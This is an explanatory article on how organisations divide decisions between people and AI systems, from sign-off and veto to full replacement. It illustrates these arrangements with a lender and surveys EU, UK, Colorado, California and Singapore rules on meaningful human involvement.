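# Choosing how people oversee, review or are replaced by AI in a given task

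## The arrangements an organisation can choose from

An organisation that gives a task to an AI system must also decide what its people will do. It can have an employee approve every decision, have somebody watch and step in, check a sample afterwards, hear complaints, or leave the system to run. Hospitals, employers, benefits offices and banks all face this choice. An oversight arrangement is a fixed division of work that sets which decisions the system makes, which a person makes, and who can change a result and when. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors who check an AI system's answers to students, predicts that such supervision will spread to less critical work as AI systems act more on their own.

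Most writing on the subject uses two labels loosely, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to several fields that used it differently. In aviation the person was there to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise serious actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. A vendor can therefore promise a human in the loop without committing to much. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that regulation has encouraged this, because a rule that exempts systems in which a person plays some role gives developers a reason to mention a person and do nothing more. Describing what happens to a single case is more useful than either label.

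### One lender, seven arrangements

Take a lender that receives 10,000 applications for small personal loans each month. An AI system reads each one, recommends approval or refusal, and scores how likely its recommendation is to be right.

Under sign-off (the usual meaning of human-in-the-loop), no applicant gets an answer until a loan officer opens the file, sees the AI's recommendation and presses a button. Officers must do this for all 10,000 files, so applicants wait when the officers fall behind.

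Under a veto (human-on-the-loop), the system's decision takes effect unless a person watching stops or changes it. The lender might hold each decision on a screen for two hours before the letter goes out, so that an officer can scan the list and pull out anything odd.

Under selective automation, the system decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to officers. The lender chooses the score at which a case counts as confident. This depends on calibrated scores, which are probabilities that match how often the system is right. For example, it should be right in 80% of the cases it scores at 80%. If the system is overconfident, its mistakes end up among the automated decisions, which no officer reviews. The lender finds out whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't check the calibration of the scores behind its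 refusals unless it lends to some of those people as a test.

With standing rules, a person sets limits before the system runs, and the system works alone within them. For example, a lender could let the system approve loans below a certain amount to existing customers, require it to refer an application to an officer when stated income does not match the bank records, and forbid it from ever lending to a minor.

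After-the-fact review means checking decisions, usually a sample, once they have taken effect, to correct later ones. For example, a lender's analyst reads 200 of last month's files and notices that the system keeps refusing self-employed people whose income is irregular but sufficient. The lender then adjusts the system, but this normally doesn't help the applicants it has already refused. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* did this kind of work when they read logs of past chats between students and an AI system and gave structured feedback on the answers.

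Review only on appeal also starts after the decision, but a person opens a file only when an applicant objects to a refusal. This is cheap, but it skews what the lender learns, since nobody appeals against a loan they should not have been given.

Under replacement, the system decides every case and no one reviews individual decisions. Managers may still watch the default rate, but no officer is named on any file.

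Some real lenders are close to this last arrangement. Upstart, an American company, supplies AI models to more than 100 banks and credit unions. For the third quarter of 2025, Upstart (2025) reported that 91% of 428,056 loans were fully automated, which leaves about 38,000 that needed human work. Upstart's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, still put the share above 90% in August 2026. The 91% covers only loans that were made, and excludes the roughly four-fifths of rate inquiries that quarter that didn't end in a loan. It also counts only human involvement that Upstart itself required, which leaves out anything the banks' own staff may do. "Human involvement" could mean either checking a payslip or making a credit decision.

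### Gates and switches

The seven arrangements differ in several ways. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) think the most important difference is causal, namely whether the process would still produce a decision if the person were removed. A person is in the loop if no run of the process can produce a decision without their contribution, as with a sign-off. A person is on the loop if every default run produces a decision without them, but in some possible run they prevent, modify or override it, as with a veto. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process steps in.

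Whether an officer makes a causal difference does not depend on effort. An officer who approves each file in two seconds is still a gate, so long as the file cannot move without the click. An officer who studies every file during the veto window and lets them all through has made no causal difference to the results. Baum and Laux still do not call that officer idle, because the officer would have resisted a bad decision.

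Baum and Laux then divide correction from outside by its timing. Correction during operation ("synchronous") is the veto, and only it can protect the current applicant from a wrong decision. Correction counts as synchronous if a person can still act before the decision takes effect, even if that is hours later. Correction after operation ("asynchronous") is after-the-fact review, which affects future decisions, for example by changing a threshold or retraining the system. Correction in advance ("anticipatory") is the standing rule. They call all three "on the loop", so their use of the phrase covers more than the veto.

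They treat correction in advance as a separate kind of control. A person who watches or audits judges whether a given decision was acceptable, while a person who writes standing rules judges whether the system's permitted range is right. They require that the limits fit a particular place of use and that somebody can revise them after seeing how the system behaves, because a limit that the lender can never revisit is just ordinary engineering. They also suggest that standing rules may stay workable for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents act too fast and too often for anyone to watch. They leave the full argument to later work.

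Appeals don't fit this scheme well. Like an audit, an appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, but like a veto, it can change the result for the individual. It is probably neatest to treat an appeal as a second decision process, started by the applicant, with the reviewer as a gate.

Baum and Laux stress that which arrangement applies always depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. In their example, the driver of a self-driving car holds three different positions in a single trip. The car asks the driver to confirm a lane change, so for lane changes the driver is a gate. The car picks its own route around traffic, but the driver can override it, so for routing the driver is a switch. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but the driver has some control if they can adjust the sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within a range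 fixed by law.

The lender's process can be just as mixed. It might require sign-off on its largest loans, let the system decide small ones within standing rules when it is confident, audit a sample of those decisions each month and hear appeals from anyone refused a loan. Asking whether the lender "has a human in the loop" is useful only for a particular type of decision, because the answer differs between types.

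### The ten-level scale

An older engineering scale describes these arrangements as ten levels of automation, from fully manual work to a machine that does everything. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, and it became the standard reference.

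In the 2000 version, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. Baum and Laux argue that the scale treats this as one more step when it is a change of kind, because at level 6 the computer no longer needs a person's approval. They seem right. Suppose the lender's only officer is ill on a Friday. At level 5 no loans go out and applicants wait until Monday. At level 6 every loan the computer suggests goes out without anyone reviewing it.

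| Arrangement | If no person acts, the application ... | A person can still change this applicant's result ... |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | waits | until the officer decides |
| Veto | takes effect when the window closes | until the window closes |
| Selective automation | takes effect if the score is high, otherwise waits | only if the system referred the case |
| Standing rules | takes effect if the rules allow it, otherwise waits or stops | only if the rules send the case to an officer |
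| After-the-fact review | takes effect | normally not at all |
| Review only on appeal | takes effect | afterwards, if the applicant objects |
| Replacement | takes effect | not at all |

In aviation, level 5 is called management by consent and level 6 is called management by exception. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, mostly because pilots wanted control. The preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. These are stated preferences and don't show which arrangement is safer. Still, the pilots were answering from experience, as 78.2% reported that automation had surprised them at some point.

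The 2000 paper also split a task into four parts: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. An organisation can automate each part to a different degree. A lender could let software collect bank statements and work out what an applicant can afford, and leave the decision to a loan officer. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research and reports that automating the gathering, analysing and acting tends to bring more benefit and less trouble than automating the decision.

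### When the person is there but does nothing

A person's place in the process does not determine whether their oversight is useful. Oversight can fail through automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or through token review, which is routine human approval that changes nothing. The two often occur together, but they are different problems. An officer with 400 files to clear before lunch may distrust the system and still approve every file because there is no time to check them.

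Baum and Laux conclude from this that a person can be in the loop without being an overseer. They reserve that word for someone who is systematically prepared and well placed to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the system's risks substantially. Someone who must click "approve" on every file but never exercises judgement does not qualify. A trained person with a working veto who reviews only a few files may protect applicants better. The distinction is relevant to meaningful human involvement, the legal standard that separates a decision made by a person from one made by a machine and merely signed by a person. The argument is conceptual, and experiments are needed to establish how often trained overseers catch errors.

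Often one employee has to both check individual outputs and help oversee the whole system. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, judging the risk, deciding and intervening. Their example is a radiologist who works with a diagnostic system, overrides it on particular scans and also reports the pattern of errors to the people responsible for the system as a whole. Baum and Laux see a conflict in such double roles, because someone whose own output depends on the process has less distance from it. They suggest putting an independent reviewer at a higher level, or building screens that show front-line workers where independent benchmarks disagree with them, though they say neither remedy removes the conflict.

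### Who chooses

The choice belongs mainly to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, but the provider, which built the system, limits the options. For example, a lender cannot have a veto window if the software sends out decisions the instant it makes them, and it cannot use selective automation if the software produces no score.

People within the deploying organisation may judge the same system differently. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published research, notes that technical teams may look at statistical performance over a whole population, while business staff may look at whether individual outcomes cross a threshold that matters to them. At the lender, an engineer could accept a low overall error rate that includes a handful of loans the credit manager finds indefensible. The review's open questions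 include when a person should step in, who that person should be and how to resolve disagreements. Management in some companies has settled part of this. One participant in the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described an explicit company-wide mandate on human oversight.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a trade-off between technical feasibility, legal and ethical legitimacy, and economic viability. It helps to consider law and ethics separately, because the staff who run a lawful arrangement can still find it unfair.

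On the technical side, Irons and colleagues find that routine tasks suit full automation, while uncertainty and reliance on experts' unwritten knowledge are reasons to keep a person involved. Complexity makes a task less suitable for full automation, but it also makes the system's errors harder for a person to spot and correct. Keeping an officer on the difficult files therefore makes sense only if the officer can tell when the system is wrong.

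Commercial pressure to automate comes from volume, speed and wages. Irons and colleagues point out that, at very large scale, every way of working leaves some cases to run without a person. A lender with 10,000 applications a month could still hire enough officers to read them all, so its choice is about cost. But full automation is a poor choice where staff must keep the skill to do the work by hand, as they would need to if the system failed for a week.

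One ethical consideration is responsibility. People should have control over the decisions they must answer for, especially when the stakes are high. Irons and colleagues turned all these criteria into a scoring rubric but tried it on only three scientific tasks, including genome annotation and growing protein crystals. For a lender, the rubric is no more than a decent checklist.

Unlike the other considerations, the law can rule out an option whatever its merits. Upstart measures automation for car loans and home-equity credit lines only up to approval, partly because some jurisdictions require human action before the money is paid out. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* includes a defence case in which national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, so that person must have more than a veto, however capable the system becomes.

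## What the law requires of human involvement

How many of the seven arrangements a lender may lawfully use depends on where its applicants live and what it decides about them. The rules in Europe and Britain depend mainly on whether a person took a real part in the decision, while Colorado's depend mainly on whether the system influenced it. The EU's AI Act covers whole categories of use, including credit scoring, however the lender divides the work between people and AI. Few rules completely ban replacing people with AI. More often, they allow it if the person affected can get a human to reconsider the case.

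### The European starting point

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a ban, although the wording suggests a right that people have to claim. An organisation therefore breaks the law by making such a decision, even if nobody objects.

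Fully automated decisions are lawful as an exception if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. The lender can therefore lawfully replace people with AI only if it also offers human review on appeal. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

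Under the European regulators' joint guidelines of February 2018, an organisation that claims automation is "necessary" must show that no less intrusive method would work. The guidelines' example of a case that may meet this test is an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically find the suitable people without an automatic first sift. The lender's argument is weaker because it could hire enough officers. It could instead ask applicants for consent, but consent is freely given only if those who refuse can still get a decision from a person.

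EU borrowers have a second protection under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, so the right applies even if a loan officer signed off on the refusal. The consumer can demand an explanation, put their point of view and have the decision reviewed.

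### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her, and SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice disagreed (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

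The Court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted, the agency would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, but it makes a scoring company's legal position depend on how its customers' loan officers behave, which the company can hardly control.

In a Dutch case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its own staff made those decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the staff's part was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before the decision. The court counted the lack of evidence against Uber and did not need proof that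 the reviewers were careless.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, says in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) that the case concerned temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) adds that the Dutch authority found a separate breach in Uber's failure to tell drivers that software was deciding about them. Uber is appealing. It calls the amount disproportionate and says that people are now involved in these decisions.

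Uber both built and used the software, but Hennis argues that the result would be the same for a company that bought it. Article 22 binds whoever decides about the person. A supplier can promise accuracy tests and logs in a contract, but it cannot provide an employee who has the authority to overturn the customer's decisions, so a lender that buys a scoring system must provide that employee itself.

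### What an overseer must be able to do under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, regulates "high-risk" uses, including assessing whether people are creditworthy, selecting job applicants, and deciding on promotion or dismissal. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

The provider must put the overseer in a position to do five things, so far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

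- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure

Under Article 26, the lender, as deployer, must use the system as instructed and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. An employer must tell workers before it starts using a high-risk system in the workplace.

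These articles set out what an overseer must be able to do, but do not require the overseer to do it in every case. A lender could comply with a sign-off, a veto or selective automation, as long as somebody competent can intervene in an individual case. Replacement is harder to defend because a system whose individual decisions nobody can override does not fit the fourth item on the list, although "appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for argument. A lender that complies with the AI Act may still be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR. If a trained officer could have overridden a refusal but never opened the file, the officer took no part in that refusal, so Article 22 still applies.

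The EU has postponed the duties for these listed uses, which were due to start in August 2026. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, says most global companies must comply by December 2027. She complains that nobody explains how to comply or who the person in the loop is. Her complaint is partly fair, because Article 26 names the qualities the person needs but sets no minimum time per case or share of errors the person must catch. Systems on the market before the start date are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, which gives deployers a reason to buy early.

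### Britain's reversed default

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

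Under Article 22B, an organisation still needs explicit consent to use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, in a significant, fully automated decision, unless a contract or law requires the decision and there is a substantial public interest. The old ban no longer applies to other decisions. Under Article 22C, a lender, for example, may refuse loans automatically if it tells applicants about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It no longer has to show that automation was necessary for the contract. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

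The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, set out its test of meaningful involvement before the new articles, in its guidance on AI and data protection. It expects reviewers to check the recommendation actively and not apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it. They must also weigh and interpret it, look at all the available input data and consider other factors. An officer who sees only a score and an "approve" button fails this test, however conscientious they are, because the screen gives them nothing else to weigh. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, still lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections.

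### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law covers more decisions, because human involvement does not by itself exempt a decision. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about loans, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services, with exemptions for many insurers and health-care bodies. It covers a decision if a system's output "materially influences" it, meaning that the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Software that only summarises or organises information for a human reader is not covered.

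It is hard to prove that a score influenced somebody who also interviewed the applicant and read their references. The state's Attorney General has responded by shifting the burden of proof. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rules, which the Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026 but which were not yet final in early December. Under these rules, an output that ranks, scores, classifies or recommends is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process.

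To rebut this presumption, the deployer needs evidence that the person who decided independently analysed substantial information other than the output, and had the time reasonably necessary, the expertise and the authority to do so. Evidence that the deployer has made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the deployer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The deployer cannot rebut it if the manager relies on the ranking alone and simply picks whoever comes first.

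A loan officer who must clear 400 files in a four-hour morning has 36 seconds for each, and the lender would struggle to call that the time reasonably necessary. An officer who analyses the bank statements independently does most of the work that the system was meant to save. Many lenders will probably accept the duties that follow from the presumption rather than try to rebut it.

Those duties are mainly about notice and appeal. The deployer must tell people that it uses such a system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe in plain language what part the system played. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required the deployer to describe the human reviewers' part too. In one of its examples, a rejected job applicant learns that an automated score counted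 equally with the interviewers' scores.

The person may then ask for "meaningful human review". Under the statute, the reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- be trained for the review
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- know the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it
- not "default to the system output"

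According to Staney, the adopted rules give the deployer 10 days to confirm such a request and 45 days to complete the review, and AI may not assist in the review. For instance, a lender could not have a second model summarise the file for the reviewer.

This right exists only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the meaning of that phrase is disputed. The August draft included a presumption about commercial reasonableness that depended on whether a decision concerned a "basic human need". SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association, asked the state to limit that term to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to make clear that it excludes lending. Whether a refused borrower can insist on human involvement may depend on how the state defines the term.

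Businesses also objected to the timetable and to the presumption itself. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for the presumption to be narrowed to the statutory standard and for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Attorney General had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replied that this does not bind future enforcement and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around.

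Enforcement is on hold for now. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had challenged the 2024 law that the new one replaces. The US Justice Department moved to join the case, and a federal court granted a stay on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of xAI and the Attorney General, as the National Law Review reported. Staney writes that the stay lasts until two weeks after the judge rules in xAI's challenge.

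### California's two sets of rules

California has separate rules for consumers and for dismissed workers. The consumer rules, issued under the state's privacy act, take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) shows in *A view from DC* that they are much narrower than Colorado's. They cover only businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

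A reviewer's involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If so, the regulations do not apply to the system. Otherwise, the business must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. There are exceptions, including one for some tools that only assess whether an applicant could do a job or a course.

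The rules protecting workers are stricter. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a human reviewer corroborate the output with supporting information, such as managers' evaluations, samples of work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. Afterwards, the worker gets written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output.

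In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour board that the company's system automatically generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically, and pointed out that supervisors could override the process. On paper, that arrangement is quite different from what SB 947 now demands, although SmarterArticles considers Amazon's defence close to it. If a supervisor who can override a termination does nothing, the worker loses the job. Under SB 947, a termination based primarily on the system cannot go ahead until somebody has found other evidence for it, so the worker stays if the reviewer does nothing.

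SmarterArticles makes a better point, which is that the reviewer may end up checking a productivity score against a personnel file full of earlier productivity scores. The list of acceptable information doesn't clearly prevent this, and relying on such a file would corroborate very little.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Applies when | What the person must do | Who must prove it | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
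| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | a significant decision is solely automated | take a real part in the decision or, under the contract and consent exceptions, review it on request | the organisation | May 2018 |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | the system has a listed high-risk use | monitor it and be able to override or stop it | the provider for the design, the deployer for staffing and logs | December 2027 |
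| Articles 22A to 22D (UK) | a significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | review it on request | the organisation | 5 February 2026 |
| SB 26-189 and rules (Colorado) | an output materially influences a consequential decision | review it on request, where commercially reasonable and without AI | the deployer, once the decider has seen a score | 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold |
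| Privacy regulations (California) | an output replaces human decision-making | analyse the output and have power to change the result; failing that, usually hear appeals or offer an opt-out | in practice, the business | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 947 (California) | an employer relies solely or primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | corroborate the output before the employer acts | the employer must confirm it in writing to the worker | 1 July 2027 |

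The organisation carries the burden under the European and British rules because both versions of the GDPR contain a general principle that whoever controls the data must be able to demonstrate compliance. Colorado reaches a similar result with a specific presumption.

### Where the law forbids replacement

The clearest bans protect people's livelihoods. SB 947 is one, and another is the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a platform such as Uber, with no exception for contract or consent. If it had applied at the time, Uber could not have defended its automatic deactivations by offering drivers an appeal.

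Biometric identification has the strictest rule, and the only one here that specifies how many people must check. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a deployer that uses a system to identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

GDPR Article 22 is a ban with three exceptions, so a lender's lawyers will spend their time on whether automation is "necessary". The British articles, the Colorado statute and California's consumer regulations allow replacement by default and attach conditions. A ban requires a person to approve every decision before it takes effect, while permission with safeguards requires fewer people, who must be able to reopen a case properly after somebody complains. Legislators who chose bans had practical reasons and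 also moral ones, which are part of the view that a person must make certain decisions.

### The temptation to add a token reviewer

*Humanwashing* argued that rules that apply only when no person takes part give organisations an incentive to add one. According to SmarterArticles, the researcher Ben Wagner named the result "quasi-automation" in 2019.

Under European regulators' 2018 guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam ruling shows that a company claiming such review needs records to support it. The SCHUFA ruling closes a related loophole, in which one company calculates the result and another signs off on it. British law sets the same standard in statute. Ministers could use Article 22D to exclude particular kinds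 of token review by name, but they could also use it to approve them.

Colorado removes most of the reward for cursory human review. A lender gains nothing there by having an officer glance at each recommendation, since a glance triggers the presumption. The reward for human review is largest under California's consumer regulations, because a reviewer who meets the test takes the whole system out of scope. Whether a system qualifies for that exemption depends on how strictly the regulator reads "review and analyze". Under SB 947, an employer can try to avoid corroborating a score by arguing that it did not rely "primarily" on the score, which was one factor among several.

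Under the AI Act, a system on the high-risk list is exempt from the Act's high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to present a decision tool as an assistant. Parliament and the member states limited the exemption by excluding any system that profiles people, so a tool that scores loan applicants cannot qualify.

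Some of the remedies create new distortions. In Colorado, it helps to show that the deployer sometimes departed from the output, and Hennis similarly advises that reviewers reach a different outcome often enough to prove that they can. But if the system is usually right, an honest reviewer will seldom disagree with it. A manager who knows that disagreement is useful evidence may want a few overrides each month just to have them on record. Planting cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch would provide better evidence, though none of these rules requires it.

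Colorado's presumption may also have the good side effect of encouraging lenders to have officers record their own judgement before opening the score, since it applies only if the officers had the output in front of them before or during the decision. If that judgement is final, the lender can fairly argue that the score did not influence the decision. If officers may revise it after seeing the score, the presumption probably applies again, but the lender has a dated record of each officer's independent judgement, which is useful evidence for a rebuttal.

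Paying for token review makes little sense once it has no legal value. A lender that can't afford 10,000 real reviews a month might do better to automate openly and spend the money on a few well-trained people who hear appeals. British law makes this easy, and the GDPR allows it if the lender can satisfy an exception. Applicants who appeal would then get far more than 36 seconds of an officer's attention, but those who don't know they can appeal, or don't bother, would get none.

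The effect of these rules depends on how they are enforced. Uber's fine is large enough to change how any company staffs its reviews. SB 947 carries penalties of up to $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue under it. In Colorado, only the Attorney General can enforce the disclosure and review duties, and until 2030 must usually give the company 60 days to fix a curable violation. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take four-tenths of one employee's time.

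## The view that the size of the possible harm should decide

One view is that, within the limits of the law, a lender should match human involvement to the harm that a wrong decision could do. Few organisations have time to review every case carefully, so they should focus on the cases where errors would do the most harm. The EU's AI Act applies the same idea by putting heavier duties on high-risk uses.

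Suppose the lender's officers can properly review only 500 of the 10,000 applications that arrive each month. A wrong decision costs the applicant about $5,000 on the 500 largest loans and about $100 on the rest, and the system gets 4% of each group wrong. It therefore makes 20 errors on the largest loans and 380 on the rest, which together cost applicants $138,000. Reviewing the 500 largest loans would cover $100,000 of that harm, compared with about $6,900 if the officers picked 500 applications at random.

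For the argument to hold, officers only need to correct more of the system's errors than they add of their own, which they can do even if they are no better than the system at judging loans.

Review can also do harm by causing delay, for example in a medical emergency. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, accept this and therefore argue that oversight should be proportional to risk. They would have a researcher confirm an AI system's choice of participants for a clinical trial. For reports of non-serious side effects, they would let the system do most of the processing and pass the cases it cannot handle to a person.

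### Singapore's grid

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), turns this view into a procedure. The framework, now in its second edition, is voluntary. Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026) explains that Singapore has no legislation specifically on AI and relies largely on guidance of this kind.

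An organisation first states its commercial aim, such as more consistent decisions, lower costs or a new product feature. It then weighs that aim against the risks, guided by its own values and the norms of the countries where it operates. Automatic approval of travel insurance, for instance, may carry less risk for individuals than algorithmic trading offered to sophisticated investors. Some risks appear only across a group. If many investors follow the same stock-picking algorithm, they may all buy or sell at the same time, making the market more volatile.

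The framework describes three degrees of human involvement, which correspond roughly to sign-off, veto and replacement. To choose between them, the organisation places the task on a grid. One axis is the probability that a decision will harm the person or organisation it concerns, and the other is the severity of that harm. A lender might fill in the grid like this:

| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
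|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | large loan, salaried applicant with a long credit record | large loan, self-employed applicant with irregular income |
| **Low severity** | small top-up loan, existing customer | small loan, applicant with no credit record |

The PDPC works through only one example, an online shop that recommends food products. A poor recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy. The shop can therefore let the system run without human intervention, whether poor recommendations are rare or common, as long as it reassesses the risk regularly. The PDPC calls this a simple illustration and suggests that organisations test the method on harder ethical dilemmas.

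Choosing an arrangement is harder when the possible harm is severe but unlikely, or minor but likely. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000 and a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100 both have an expected cost of $10, but they call for different arrangements. Auditors will soon notice an error that occurs in one case in ten, and appeals can correct much of it. An officer looking for the rare disaster would have to read 10,000 files, on average, to find one. The PDPC's one-page summary, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), doesn't show this difference because it combines severity and probability on a single scale from low to high.

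The grid isn't meant to settle the matter alone. The PDPC lists further factors that an organisation may consider:

- whether the harm is physical or intangible
- whether it is reversible, and whether the person affected can get recourse
- whether it is "operationally feasible or meaningful" to involve a human

The lender can usually reverse a wrong refusal on appeal, but not if the applicant has lost a house purchase in the meantime. As examples of the third factor, the PDPC says sign-off is not feasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. For safety-critical systems, it recommends that a person be able to take control, or at least that the system give them enough information to shut it down safely.

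### How companies have used it

The framework describes two companies that made opposite choices. Grab, a Singapore-based ride-hailing company, chose to have AI replace people in allocating trips. It makes over 5,000 allocations a minute, so if a person needed ten seconds to check each one, more than 800 people would have to be checking at any given moment. Grab also reasoned that a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life. It still reviews the model's performance continuously.

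Both of Grab's reasons favour replacing people with AI, so its choice was fairly easy. It would have been much harder if a wrong allocation could ruin someone, because the possible harm would be serious enough to need a person, but there would still be too many allocations for people to handle. Grab's published reasons also don't cover drivers' earnings. One bad trip hardly matters to a driver, but a driver who keeps getting bad trips loses income, and a company that assesses each allocation separately will miss this.

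Suade Labs sells software that helps financial institutions produce regulatory reports and work out how rules affect them. It chose to have people sign off on the output because interpreting it takes some legal or policy knowledge, and because a wrong recommendation could put a client in costly breach of regulations. Suade chose looser supervision for tuning the model. By default, the model gives more false alarms so that it misses fewer problems, but people can adjust this because some users prefer the reverse.

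The grid's axes don't cover Suade's first reason, which concerns what a person can contribute. That is separate from how much damage an error would do. However high the stakes are, an expert in banking regulation may spot a mistake in Suade's output that an untrained clerk would miss.

DBS, a Singapore bank, combined the grid with an AI model's confidence scores. According to the PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, the bank's older system produced many false alarms about money laundering, so DBS built the model to filter them. Nobody reviews alerts that the model marks as false with high confidence. Staff review alerts when the model's confidence is lower, and examine those with a high risk rating in detail. DBS calls this "human-over-the-loop", but it is closer to selective automation, so it depends on well-calibrated confidence scores.

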